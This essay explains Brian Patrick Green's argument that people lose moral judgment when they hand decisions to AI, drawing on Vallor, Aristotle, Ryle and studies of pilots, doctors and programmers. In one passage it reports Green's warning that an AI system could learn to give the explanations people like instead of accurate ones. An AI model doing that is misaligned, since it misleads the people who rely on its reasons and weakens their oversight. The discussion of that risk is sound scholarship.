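# Brian Patrick Green on AI and moral deskilling

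## Brian Patrick Green and the meaning of moral deskilling

Moral deskilling is a decline in people's ability to make moral decisions when they stop making them themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea from an older one in the sociology of factory work. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University in California, has applied it to artificial intelligence since 2017. He worries that people who let AI systems decide for them will become worse at deciding from lack of practice, just when people's growing power makes their decisions matter most.

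Green took his first degree in genetics and worked in molecular biology before deciding that lab work was not for him, as he told Charles Camosy in *Church needed as moral voice as AI technology expands, expert says* (2019). He then taught high school for two years in the Marshall Islands, where he saw the effects of nuclear testing and rising seas, and he traces his interest in technology to that time. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' page *Brian Green*, he then earned a doctorate in ethics and social theory at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley. He now directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center, which is part of Santa Clara University, and teaches AI ethics to graduate engineering students. He also belongs to the AI Research Group, made up of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists who work under the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture.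 Straus (2026) recounts in *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?* that the group began after Pope Francis asked an Irish bishop, Paul Tighe, to find out who was building AI and who was thinking seriously about its ethics.

Green has written about moral deskilling mostly in short essays and in parts of longer works:

- 21 November 2017: *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, a list of ten issues. The eighth is "Moral De-Skilling & Debility".
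- August 2018: *Ethical Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, a journal article on twelve issues, with separate sections on moral deskilling and on dependency.
- 15 March 2019: *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, his main essay on the subject. It grew out of two talks he gave in October and November 2018.
- 18 August 2020: *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, an update of the 2017 list under the same main title, now with sixteen issues.
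- 18 March 2025: *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, an essay that separates deskilling from dependency.
- Late 2025: *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a book by thirteen members of the AI Research Group. Paul Scherz and Green were its lead authors, and half of its sixth chapter deals with deskilling.

In an earlier opinion piece, written after the Germanwings crash of 2015, Green discussed the skills of airline pilots but did not yet apply the idea of deskilling to moral skills. The Markkula Center quotes the piece in *The Ethics of Autopilot*.

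### From the factory to moral skill

The word "deskilling" comes from the study of labor. Harry Braverman, a metalworker and socialist, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers had taken the thinking out of manual work. In his account, managers planned the job, workers carried out the motions, and the knowledge craftsmen had once held was "locked away in business suites", as Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) puts it.

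Braverman thought the detailed division of labor, which breaks up a single craft, was peculiar to capitalism, as the textbook *Sociocultural Systems* explains. He did not object to specialization as such. Every known society has had some division of labor between crafts, with one person baking and another building. Unlike a joiner who makes whole chairs, someone who drills the same hole in every chair leg has no trade and can easily be replaced by a cheaper worker or a machine.

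Vallor, who was at Santa Clara when she took up this idea and is now at the University of Edinburgh, asked whether the same thing could happen to moral skill. *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) examines the case of soldiers. In it, she points out that deskilling can be bad because workers may lose income, independence and power, but also because the skill may be worth having for its own sake. Many people would find it sad if nobody could make beautiful and useful objects by hand any more, even if machines made plenty of them, and Vallor thinks moral skill has far more of this kind of value than craft skill does. Soldiers learn to use force ethically by repeatedly analyzing situations, deliberating and acting. If automated weapons take over these tasks, soldiers lose the practice. Vallor thinks the danger remains even where a human supervises the weapon.

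She made the general case in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, published online in 2014 and in print in March 2015. She claims that information and communications technologies can contribute to the moral deskilling of the people who use them, and she gives three examples. The first is automated weapons, which she carried over from the military paper. The second is new media practices, because people who spread their attention over several screens get less practice in attending to the person in front of them. The third is social robots, because a family that leaves an aging parent with a machine has fewer occasions to learn what caring for someone involves.

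The "upskilling" in Vallor's title matters as much as the deskilling. Factory automation devalued machinists' knowledge but created demand for new skills among engineers and office workers, and she thinks technology could likewise erode people's moral skills or improve them. She sees the potential for improvement as rich but mostly unused, because market and cultural forces do not currently favor it, and she suggests that someone may have to intervene. In a later paper, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, she went further, saying that the only acceptable use of AI and automation is to support people's own moral and intellectual growth.

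Green credits Vallor with the idea of moral deskilling, but he makes a stronger claim. Vallor describes a potential for deskilling, and in the military paper she says that whether a given technology deskills anyone is an empirical question to be settled case by case. Green predicts in his 2019 essay that people will hand decisions to AI and lose the skill of making them unless they make an effort to keep it. Braverman blamed employers for deskilling, but Green sees moral deskilling as one small effect of a very long human drive toward specialization, and he partly blames ordinary people, who in some sense want to be distracted and looked after.

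### Virtue and practical wisdom

Green and Vallor both draw on virtue ethics, the tradition that puts a person's character at the center of morality. A virtue is a stable excellence of character, such as courage or justice, that someone forms by repeatedly acting that way. In Vallor's example, a child starts learning honesty by copying someone honest and telling the truth when told to. After years of repetition, she comes to see honesty as good in itself and learns whom to tell the truth to, when, how, and how much of it to tell.

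That last ability is practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. Rules offer only limited guidance here. A doctor may be sure that lying to patients is wrong and still not know how much to tell a frightened man whose daughter is in the room.

Aristotle observes in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.8 that young people can become good at geometry and mathematics, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. He explains that practical wisdom deals with particular cases as well as universal truths, and that people learn about particular cases through experience, which takes time. Green cites this chapter in his 2018 article. He writes that children may be kind and well-behaved but are not known for discernment, and that an AI that made adults' choices for them could keep adults in the same condition. Aristotle is explaining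 how people acquire practical wisdom, and he does not say here whether they can lose it.

The relation between moral skill and virtue is less settled. For Vallor, the skill is necessary for virtue but not enough. A man has the skill but lacks the virtue if he sees exactly what he owes his brother and fails to do it, or does it only because the neighbors are watching. The 2025 book by thirteen authors draws the distinction less strictly, stating that moral skills may properly be called virtues. Vallor's version is more useful here because it separates claims about people's judgment from claims about their goodness.

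### What Green's definition covers

Green opens the 2019 essay by defining moral deskilling as "the loss of skill at making moral decisions", which he attributes to "lack of experience and practice".

Moral deskilling is defined partly by its cause, so not every decline in moral judgment counts. A judge who rules badly because she is exhausted or took a bribe is not morally deskilled. It is also not enough to show that people decide worse while an AI is advising them. They would have to decide worse on their own afterwards because they had gone without practice.

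Moral deskilling could happen to a shift manager who used to decide for herself whether to excuse employees who missed work. She heard each person out, thought about what was fair to the others, and lived with the result. Then her company bought a program that recommends an answer, and for five years she has clicked "accept". This is delegation, which includes accepting a system's recommendation without weighing the matter as well as letting the system decide outright. When the program goes down and an employee comes to her office, she no longer knows what to ask him.

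Losing a technical skill is different from moral deskilling. A driver who has followed a navigation app for years may no longer be able to find his way across his own city, but his moral judgment is no worse for it. The distinction can be hard to draw because many technical skills have moral stakes. In their 2025 book, for example, Scherz, Green and their co-authors class flying an airliner as a technical skill with moral importance, not as a virtue, even though passengers' lives depend on it.

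Dependency means being unable to do something without the AI, whether or not any human ever had the skill. A traveler who never knew Thai loses no skill by reading a menu through a translation app, but she still can't order dinner when her battery dies. In his 2025 essay, Green distinguishes dependency from deskilling by asking what the human could do before. If a person used to do the job and no longer can, that is deskilling. If the AI does something no human could do, nobody has lost a skill, but people now need the AI for that job. Deskilling can also lead to dependency, as it has for the shift manager. Green thinks the trade is probably worth making in most individual cases, but he is alarmed by the cumulative effect, a world in which people choose their ends and can reach them only through machines. In the 2020 list, he compares relying on AI for thinking to a child's reliance on an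 adult.

Charles Ess, a scholar of digital media ethics, uses the term "no-skilling" for cases where people never acquire the skill at all. A boy who has asked a chatbot how to settle every quarrel since he was nine may be bad at settling them at twenty, but he has not lost a skill, so on a strict reading Green's definition excludes him. Green clearly means to include him. In 2018 he worried that AI could deny people the chance to grow up through making their own choices, and in 2020 that it might "stunt" moral development. The 2025 book counts as deskilled both those who never acquire the habits and skills they need and those who fail to maintain them. This wider usage is reasonable, but it joins two claims that need different evidence. To show that the manager has got worse, a researcher would compare her with her earlier self. Because the boy never had the skill, the researcher would have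 to compare him with young people who grew up without the chatbot.

### Absolute and relative deskilling

The thirteen authors distinguish between absolute and relative deskilling, which Green's definition does not. Absolute deskilling is a decline in skill against a fixed standard, while relative deskilling is a decline relative to the skill people need. Relative deskilling can happen even to people whose skill is steady or improving, if life grows complicated faster than they learn.

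An example with made-up numbers shows the difference. Suppose a hospital social worker faces 80 kinds of moral problem in her job and can judge 60 of them well, though nobody counts moral problems this way.

| | Problems she judges well | Problems the job brings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| After absolute deskilling | 48 | 80 | 60% |
| After relative deskilling | 66 | 110 | 60% |

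Either way, she lacks the skill to handle two problems in five, and the two outcomes could look the same from the outside. But if she has gone from 60 to 48, she has lost skill, and making her own decisions again might restore it. If she has gone from 60 to 66, she is better at her work than she has ever been. Telling her to stop delegating would not address her difficulty, because it comes from the thirty new kinds of problem that new treatments and rules have created.

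Green's 2019 definition describes absolute deskilling, since it refers to a loss through lack of practice. So does a line he added in 2020, in which he imagines future people failing at problems their ancestors could perhaps have solved. But in the 2019 essay he also warns that AI will make normal life too complicated for most people to understand, which is a worry about relative deskilling.

Scherz, Green and their co-authors consider relative deskilling unavoidable as the world becomes harder to manage, and they see AI as part of the remedy. For example, satellites scan the earth's whole land surface every day, producing more images than any group of people could look at. An AI can look at them all and flag changes for humans to follow up. The co-authors count this as upskilling. It is also clearly dependency by the test in Green's 2025 essay, because the job can't be done without the machine.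 In the book, Green and his co-authors partly concede this, warning that systems run by AI can become extremely fragile in radically new situations and recommending some redundancy for critical functions.

Relative deskilling is hard to measure because it requires quantifying both what people can do and what the world demands. Measuring absolute deskilling requires only a fixed standard. This is easy enough for driving or computer programming, since an examiner can set the same test twice, ten years apart. The authors admit that it could be harder for moral skills.

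## The argument that moral judgment weakens without practice

Green does not set out his argument as a list of premises, but his 2019 essay and his other writings contain these five:

1. Some moral decisions are hard, and people need skill to make them well.
2. People gain this skill, and keep it, by making moral decisions themselves.
3. People will delegate more and more of these decisions to AI.
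4. Nothing will replace the lost practice unless people make an effort to replace it.
5. People will still need the skill, because AI systems make mistakes and human power is growing.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, people will get worse at hard moral decisions unless they make that effort. Premise 5 is the reason for making it. Green's examples of hard decisions are resisting pressure to do evil, working out what is right, and judging complex cases.

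An invented case shows how the premises fit together. Ruth runs the hardship fund at a warehouse with 600 workers. Every three months about 40 ask for help, and she has $30,000, enough for 15 grants of $2,000. Most requests are easy to judge, and she pays the forklift driver whose kitchen burned down. She has more trouble with a packer who gambled away his rent and has two children at home. For three years Ruth reads every request and phones people when she is unsure. Once she turns down a man who wrote only two lines, and a month later she learns he was sleeping in his car. After that she always phones the people who write least.

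Then the company buys an AI system that ranks the requests. At first Ruth still reads them all, but she agrees with the ranking nearly every time, so she stops. For six years she approves the top 15 names and spends the time she saves on rosters and invoices. One spring the river floods the town. Nearly all 600 workers apply, and the company raises the fund to $1 million. The system ranks people by lost wages, which worked well enough in ordinary months. Now it puts supervisors with dry houses above cleaners who have lost everything, and Ruth sees nothing wrong when she looks down the list.

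### Ordinary decisions and hard ones

Green thinks people can handle much of morality on autopilot, since most find it easy not to lie, steal or commit violence. He thinks the rest takes skill, as landing a plane does.

In 2022, the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worried about more ordinary decisions. According to Yang's (2026) article *Against Moral Deference*, published in an undergraduate philosophy journal, they fear that people's practical wisdom will suffer as AI gradually takes over everyday judgments, such as whom to hire and who should get a loan. If they are right, people can't safely hand routine cases to AI and keep only the difficult ones.

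The two views are closer than they look. Green's "autopilot" is habit. A cashier who never thinks of taking money from the till is still being honest herself and hasn't delegated anything. Sorting hardship requests is different, because even a dull request takes a little judgment. Green's remark about easy morality doesn't imply that Ruth could safely give the dull requests to a machine.

Ruth would also find it difficult to keep only the hard requests, because she can't tell which ones are hard until she has read them, whereas a pilot knows when he is about to land. The two lines from the man in his car looked like the easiest refusal in the pile. Eisikovits and Feldman seem to be right at least that people learn to recognize an unusual case by handling a lot of usual ones.

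Yang is more hopeful about automating routine work. In Yang's example, a hospital committee is deciding who gets an organ. An AI system compiles the medical data, finds inconsistencies in the records and calculates each patient's chance of survival, so the committee has more time to discuss how to weigh quality of life against length of life. Yang's view is plausible for calculations, but less so for reading hardship requests, because Ruth has to decide what matters while she reads. Yang accepts that routine tasks may build the judgment people need for harder ones, and would not let children rely much on AI. Yang thinks adults can go back to doing the routine work themselves whenever they feel the need to sharpen their skills, but Ruth never felt that need.

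### Delegation and lost practice

Yang also doubts that people will delegate as much as Eisikovits and Feldman fear. An AI system can't feel guilt or suffer punishment, so humans remain responsible for what it recommends, which gives them a reason to stay involved. Yang borrows a distinction from the philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku between heeding advice and deferring to it. Someone who heeds an AI considers its advice carefully and then decides for herself, while someone who defers replaces her judgment with the AI's.

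Yang considers an objection based on the work of Albert Borgmann, a philosopher of technology. A man comes home tired and knows that a walk would refresh him, but he sits down in front of the television with a beer. People might accept an AI's moral advice in the same way. Yang replies that moral decisions often have higher stakes than an evening at home, so people will make more effort. But Ruth stopped reading even though she was responsible for the fund throughout. Responsibility keeps people careful mainly when they expect to find out about their mistakes, and Ruth found out about the man in the car by chance. Experiments are needed to find out how often people heed and how often they defer.

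Even if people do delegate, they might get their practice elsewhere. Ruth could spend the hours she saves coaching a girls' soccer team, where she would have plenty of quarrels to settle. Whether this would help her run the fund depends on how general moral skill is. Aristotle describes a person of practical wisdom as someone who deliberates well about the good life in general, not about one part of it such as health. If he is right, coaching might preserve Ruth's judgment, and AI would have to take over much more of her life before she lost it. If moral skill is narrower than that, six years of clicking could ruin her judgment of hardship requests without harming her judgment outside work. Green's broadest prediction, that people will become worse at ethics as a whole, therefore depends on AI spreading through most of life. He expects that it will, and wrote in 2019 that humanity would turn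 over "vast areas of decision-making" to automated systems.

### Whether people can lose practical wisdom

Aristotle, on whom Green relies, raises an objection to the premise that people keep moral skill by using it. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.5, three chapters before the passage on young people that Green cites, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from skills such as building. He describes a skill as a reasoned state and says that people can forget a state that is only reasoned but cannot forget practical wisdom.

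Aristotle does think people can lose practical wisdom in another way. In the same chapter he says that pleasure and pain can ruin a man's judgment about what to do, though not his judgment about triangles, so that he no longer sees what he ought to aim at. On this account, Ruth might lose her practical wisdom through comfort even if she could not lose it through lack of practice. That would fit Green's suspicion that people partly want technology to look after them, but it would not be deskilling as Green defines it.

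In 1958, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle posed a puzzle about forgetting, which *Remembering what is right* (Doyle, 2020) quotes. Someone asks a man whether he knows the difference between right and wrong, and the man replies, "Well, I did learn it once, but I have forgotten it." Ryle thought this exchange ridiculous, though nobody would think so if the man had forgotten his Latin.

Dougherty (2020), in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, explains that Ryle's solution was to include caring in moral knowledge. On this view, a woman can be good at tennis without caring about doing well at it, but she doesn't know right from wrong unless she cares about doing right. She might stop caring, but that would not be forgetting. Ryle kept changing his mind about whether virtue is a kind of knowledge. In 1945 he called it a kind of know-how, and in 1972 he concluded that it was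 not knowledge at all.

In *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2019) argues against Ryle that people can lose moral knowledge in the same ways as other knowledge, including by forgetting it. Dougherty describes a gap McGrath had already found in Ryle's reasoning: if caring is only one part of moral knowledge, a person might keep caring and forget the rest.

Green can accept most of Ryle's view, because Ryle was discussing the general difference between right and wrong, which children know fairly well. Ruth still knows that cruelty is wrong, and she would be upset if someone told her about the cleaners, but she has lost the ability to notice them on the list.

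Aristotle is harder to answer, because practical wisdom is the ability to judge particular cases. Green's best reply may be that few people have it in full. Someone with full practical wisdom would have realized that she was losing touch and gone back to reading the requests. Ruth had only the ordinary, partial kind, and Aristotle gives no reason to think that it would last without use.

It also matters whether virtue is itself a skill. Dougherty credits Julia Annas with leading a revival of this idea and names Matt Stichter among its other defenders. If they are right, and virtue fades as other skills do, Ruth may have become a less just person as well as a worse judge of requests. Dougherty thinks the idea still faces Ryle's problem, since virtue seems to require caring and skill does not. He suggests caring could be a skill too, but says nobody has argued for this very firmly.

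Aristotle has a different reason for separating virtue from skill. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose is better than one who plays it by accident, but a man who cheats his sister on purpose is worse than one who does it by accident. Green's argument can hold despite this objection, because it requires only Vallor's weaker view that virtue requires moral skill but is not the same thing. He could then say that Ruth's judgment has declined and leave open whether her character has.

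Ess (2025) calls it "no-skilling" when people never learn a skill, so these points about forgetting don't apply. He compares students who have ChatGPT write their essays with the schoolboys in Kierkegaard who copy the answers from the back of the book and think they have cheated their teacher.

Aristotle's passage on young people supports Green's premise about practice, which is therefore more secure for the young than for adults who already have good judgment. But Ess's worst forecast, a whole generation without these virtues, depends on politics as well as AI. He imagines a "techno-monarchy" that has taken away democratic freedoms and public education that teaches people to think for themselves. Without such a regime, young people would still face many moral decisions at home, at school and among friends, unless they started asking AI about those too.

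### Whether people will still need the skill

Ruth's loss of skill might not matter much if an AI system judged hardship requests better than she ever did. Green replies partly that AI makes mistakes, and Yang supports this with a calculation. If an AI system gets each moral judgment right 95% of the time, its chance of getting every judgment right is about 77% (0.95⁵) for a decision that requires five in a row, and just under 60% for one that requires ten.

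This arithmetic assumes that the mistakes are independent and that one mistake spoils the decision. It also applies to a person who is right 95% of the time, so it doesn't show that people should decide instead of AI. It is more useful to have someone who makes different mistakes from the AI and can catch some of the AI's. Ruth could have done this in the flood if she had kept her skill.

Green's other reason is the growth of human power. His 2018 article follows the philosopher Hans Jonas, who warned that human power had outgrown an ethics made for smaller scales. A Roman emperor who hated a foreign people had to march or sail an army to them, and however mad he was, he could not burn their cities in minutes. Green writes that people in the past were too weak to do many things that they now have to restrain themselves from doing. This is a good reason for presidents and generals to keep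 exercising their moral judgment, but a weaker one for Ruth, whose power has grown only from $30,000 to $1 million.

Eisikovits and Feldman ask what there would be to worry about if AI decisions became fairer than human ones. As Yang reconstructs it, their answer draws on Aristotle's view that human beings flourish by using reason well, which includes exercising practical wisdom. On this view, Ruth would lose something by leaving her decisions to AI even if every ranking were perfect. Readers who don't accept Aristotle's claim that human beings have a distinctive function may find this argument less persuasive.

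Some philosophers also object to taking moral beliefs on someone else's word, even when the other person is right. Doyle describes a shopper who hears over a loudspeaker that sweaters are 20% off and believes it, which is fine. But if a stranger shouts that fur is murder and the shopper believes it without thinking, something seems to have gone wrong. The same objection would apply to Ruth on the first day she accepted the ranking without thinking, when her skill was still intact.

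### Law, government and specialists

People delegated moral decisions long before AI. In 2019 Green conceded that specialists already make and enforce laws, so most people have to think less about their moral choices than they would in anarchy. He wrote that AI "would merely extend this power", though to more of life and with more control. This concession is awkward for his argument, because if centuries of law have not left people unable to make moral judgments, extending that power through AI might not either.

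One reply is that the law leaves many moral decisions to individuals. It forbids Ruth to steal from the fund but lets her decide whom to help, and the ranking system takes over that decision.

Green gave a different reply in 2025, arguing that when people delegate a job to another person, a human still knows how to do it and can explain how. If Ruth had given the requests to her colleague Omar, he would have learned to judge them and could have taught her successor, but nobody learns to judge them when she leaves them to the ranking system.

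This is a good answer for the warehouse, which keeps the skill as long as Omar stays. But Ruth's own judgment would have faded just as much after six years of leaving everything to Omar. Green's reply therefore supports a claim about what humanity as a whole can still do, but not about what each person can.

The part about explaining is weaker. Green recognized in a 2018 article that people can't always explain their decisions well, and Yang points out that language models can already explain their reasoning in conversation. But these explanations may be false. Green warned in the same article that an AI system could learn to give the explanations people like instead of accurate ones.

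Green described in 2019 how people first put specialized knowledge and muscle into particular humans, then into machines, and are now putting intelligence itself into machines. Specialization makes societies efficient and lets them do complicated things. It also makes them fragile, because efficiency removes the spare training and resources that would help in a disaster. Simpler societies are tougher, but they waste talent and can't coordinate large projects. Few people in rich countries could now run a subsistence farm, and Green thinks this is partly good, because it frees them for other work.

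Green's 2018 article points out that where electricity is unreliable, people keep wood or kerosene as a backup for cooking and heating. Where it is reliable, they mostly don't, and a long power cut could shut down water, sanitation and hospitals. In Green's argument, dependence is enough to make a society fragile, even without deskilling. A country that can't pay wages when its AI systems fail is fragile whether or not any clerk ever knew how to do the job by hand. Deskilling makes this worse, because former clerks can't step in.

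He also worried in 2019 that very few people would be able to tell when AI was making mistakes. For work that people used to do themselves, that would happen only through deskilling. Even if 600 requests were too many for Ruth to rank by hand, dependency alone would not have stopped her from seeing what was wrong with the list.

Farming is an imperfect model for moral judgment because a few farmers can feed everyone else, but no specialist can be fair to Ruth's children for her.

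### Adults as children and "enslaved masters"

Green's comparison of adults with children became bleaker between 2018 and 2020. In 2018 he wrote that AI systems might be like children to us now but could soon be more like parents. In 2020 he pictured middle-aged people who look after both children and elderly parents but depend on AI to guide them. He wrote that there would then be no human adults left, and that if the AI failed, people could be like lost children.

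Real parents usually try to make their children independent. They let a girl of six choose her socks and a girl of sixteen choose her friends. A company could design an AI system to hand decisions back to people in a similar way, which would train their judgment. Green's comparison is therefore an objection only to AI that keeps making people's decisions for them.

The comparison with children also combines the claim that adults would have a child's poor judgment with the claim that they would be as helpless as lost children when the AI failed. The first claim requires deskilling in the wider sense that includes Ess's no-skilling, because adults would judge that poorly only if they had lost their moral skill or never acquired it. Dependency alone could cause the helplessness. In 2025 Green added that a life under the care of AI "nannies" would be undignified even if it were pleasant. That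 objection would still apply if adults kept all their skill and never used it.

In the same 2025 essay, Green makes an argument about ends (what people want) and means (how they get it). If AI can drive people wherever they want to go, write whatever they want to write and teach them whatever they want to learn, they still choose their ends but no longer have any part in the means. Green calls such people "enslaved masters". He takes the idea from the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's reading of Hegel, in which a master depends on his slave because the slave does all the work. Green adds that AI can also change people's ends, through recommendations, nudges and addiction, until even their wants are not really their own.

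This argument requires only that people depend on AI. People who could never have achieved their ends without it would be "enslaved masters" in Green's sense just as much as people who had lost the skill to do so.

It does, however, suggest how such dependency could lead to deskilling. As Yang explains Aristotle, people wish for ends and deliberate about means. Ruth's end is to help the workers who need it most, which hardly anyone would dispute. Deciding who they are is the morally difficult part, and she has left that to the ranking system. A person who chooses only ends therefore gives up most of her practice in moral judgment.

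The comparison with slavery is less convincing. A patient who wants to get well lets a surgeon decide how, and nobody thinks this makes her a slave. Green accepts that people need fire and electricity, but he says depending on intelligence is "another thing entirely" without arguing for this at any length.

The comparison works better when it is about the people who control the AI. In 2019 Green quoted C. S. Lewis's remark that man's power over nature turns out to be the power of some men over others. If Ruth can't judge hardship requests without the ranking system, the company that sells it can raise the price or change what counts as hardship, and she will find it hard to refuse.

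## Evidence from pilots, doctors and people who take moral advice from AI

Green supports his premise about practice mainly by comparing moral decisions with flying an airliner. In 2019 he wrote that whole flights could already be automated, but that airlines and pilots had chosen to use autopilot only for the uneventful parts. Pilots still handled takeoff and landing, he explained, because those parts need the most skill, and pilots who lost that skill might be unable to take over in an emergency. If he is right, at least one profession has anticipated deskilling and arranged its work to prevent it.

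### Why pilots take off and land by hand

Pilots do nearly always take off and land by hand, but mostly for other reasons. In *Autopilot*, an article for the British pilots' union BALPA, Hammond says that fewer than 1% of landings are automatic. According to FlightGlobal, airliners have been able to land automatically since the mid-1960s. This helps when visibility is poor, but in clear weather the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Hammond explains that an automatic landing is in many ways more work for the crew than a manual one, that most airports lack the equipment or don't need it, and that controllers have to leave bigger gaps between aircraft.

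Green's claim about takeoff was weaker. When he wrote, no airliner had a certified automatic takeoff system, so airlines could not have been holding back from using one. The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer had outlined the idea in a 2014 patent document. It announced on 30 November 2026 that Brazil's aviation regulator had certified its system, the first for a commercial aircraft, according to Ryan (2026) in *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*. Pilots still push the thrust levers forward and keep the jet on the runway centerline, with some automatic help from the rudder. Charpentreau (2026) writes in *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* that the software then raises the nose and controls the first part of the climb.

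Embraer argues that the system would make takeoffs more consistent, so a jet could carry more fuel or payload from a short runway. Avelo, an American airline, gave this as one of its reasons for ordering 50 of the jets. If Avelo's pilots lose practice at takeoffs, it will be because the airline wants to fly from short runways like the one at Key West.

Regulators share Green's worry. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand, and its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) urged airlines to give pilots more manual practice when the workload was low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave a similar warning twelve years later. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) describes airline policies that range from full automation except during takeoff and landing to switching it off whenever possible. EASA recommends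 manual practice but does not require it, and is more cautious than the FAA about letting pilots practice on commercial flights.

So some airlines make the effort that Green thinks is necessary, and others make much less. This fits his premise that lost practice won't be replaced unless people work to replace it, but it undermines his account of the profession as having already dealt with the problem.

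### Which skills the pilots kept

Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, studied how years of automation had affected pilots' ability to fly without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of that time in planes with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers varied the amount of automation, graded the flying, and asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

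Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with all the flying aids off, yet most could still read the instruments and control the plane well. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they kept to an assigned speed better with less help. They strayed from it on 2 of 32 occasions using the basic instruments alone, compared with 12 of 32 when a display showed them how to move the controls and a computer managed the throttle.

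The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons and charts, which they had all learned to do but no longer practiced. Only one pilot finished without a significant error.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
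| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

The pilots still knew how to work the radio equipment, but they had trouble when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four of them read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it.

Casner's team also made some instruments fail and secretly switched off the warnings for those failures. The pilots nearly always said that something looked wrong, but they were worse at working out what it was. When their own altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots never checked the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

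Moral judgment seems more like navigation than steering. Ruth, who ran the hardship fund, had to notice what was odd about a request, find out more, and decide what mattered. If such skills fade as the pilots' navigation apparently did, Green's premise about practice is true of the skills that matter most to his argument.

But the result also casts doubt on Green's division of the flight. He thought autopilot was safe for the uneventful parts because they require the least skill, but those are the parts when pilots keep track of where the plane is, or stop doing so. In Casner's study, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect). This is closer to what Eisikovits and Feldman fear about routine decisions.

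If paying attention to the computer preserves a pilot's skill, then someone who weighs an AI's advice may keep more of her judgment than someone who merely accepts it. But perhaps the inattentive pilots were always worse at navigation, and 16 pilots are too few to tell. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), John Hansman of MIT called that number reasonable, given how expensive such experiments are.

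Casner tested each pilot only once, so he had to infer that they had once been better. He describes a 1971 experiment that supports this inference. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months, and tested them again. Their control of the plane held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated.

Even so, a pilot can look up the right heading on a chart, but there is no such reference for deciding how much to give a packer who gambled away his rent. Pilots also rarely get to navigate by radio beacon outside work, whereas people make moral decisions everywhere.

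### Germanwings and the case for overriding pilots

Four years before the 2019 essay, Green was more willing to give up some of pilots' skill. In March 2015, a Germanwings copilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In an op-ed that the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics quotes, Green acknowledged that full automation would leave pilots monitoring a computer and less able to handle an emergency. But he wrote that if computers were now more reliable than pilots, it might be time to consider a shift, and he suggested a system that would override a pilot who headed for the ground.

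He did not insist on it, writing that people might decide computer errors were too dangerous, or might prefer accidents caused by human error to those caused by failed technology. Still, he was weighing skill against safety, which seems right for flying, since few passengers would choose the more dangerous plane to keep its pilot in practice. By 2019 he was unwilling to make the same trade-off for moral decisions, and he wrote that AI must not make them for people.

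Full automation takes away nearly all of a pilot's practice, but an override takes away almost none, because a pilot could fly by hand for thirty years without ever setting it off. Ruth's company could likewise have blocked her from paying a grant to herself and left every other decision to her. So Green could accept some machine limits on moral choices without giving up his argument about practice.

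The crash is also a poor example of deskilling, because the copilot knew how to fly and used that ability to kill people. In Vallor's terms, he lacked virtue, which more practice at landing would not have given him.

### Doctors and programmers

The best-known evidence that people get worse at a job after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. They studied four centers that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

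Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This is the kind of comparison needed to test Green's claim. But Budzyń's team did not assign doctors to use AI at random, and the patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

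Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to point one out, in which case they might recover quickly once they stopped using it. The results of the studies are also mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on later work by Okumura and colleagues, describes their result as reassuring.

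An experiment on programmers gives firmer evidence about cause, though about a different kind of loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library and chose at random who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it. Those who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and had not finished the work significantly faster.

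People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than people who had it write the code. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to either approach, so the keener learners may just have asked more questions.

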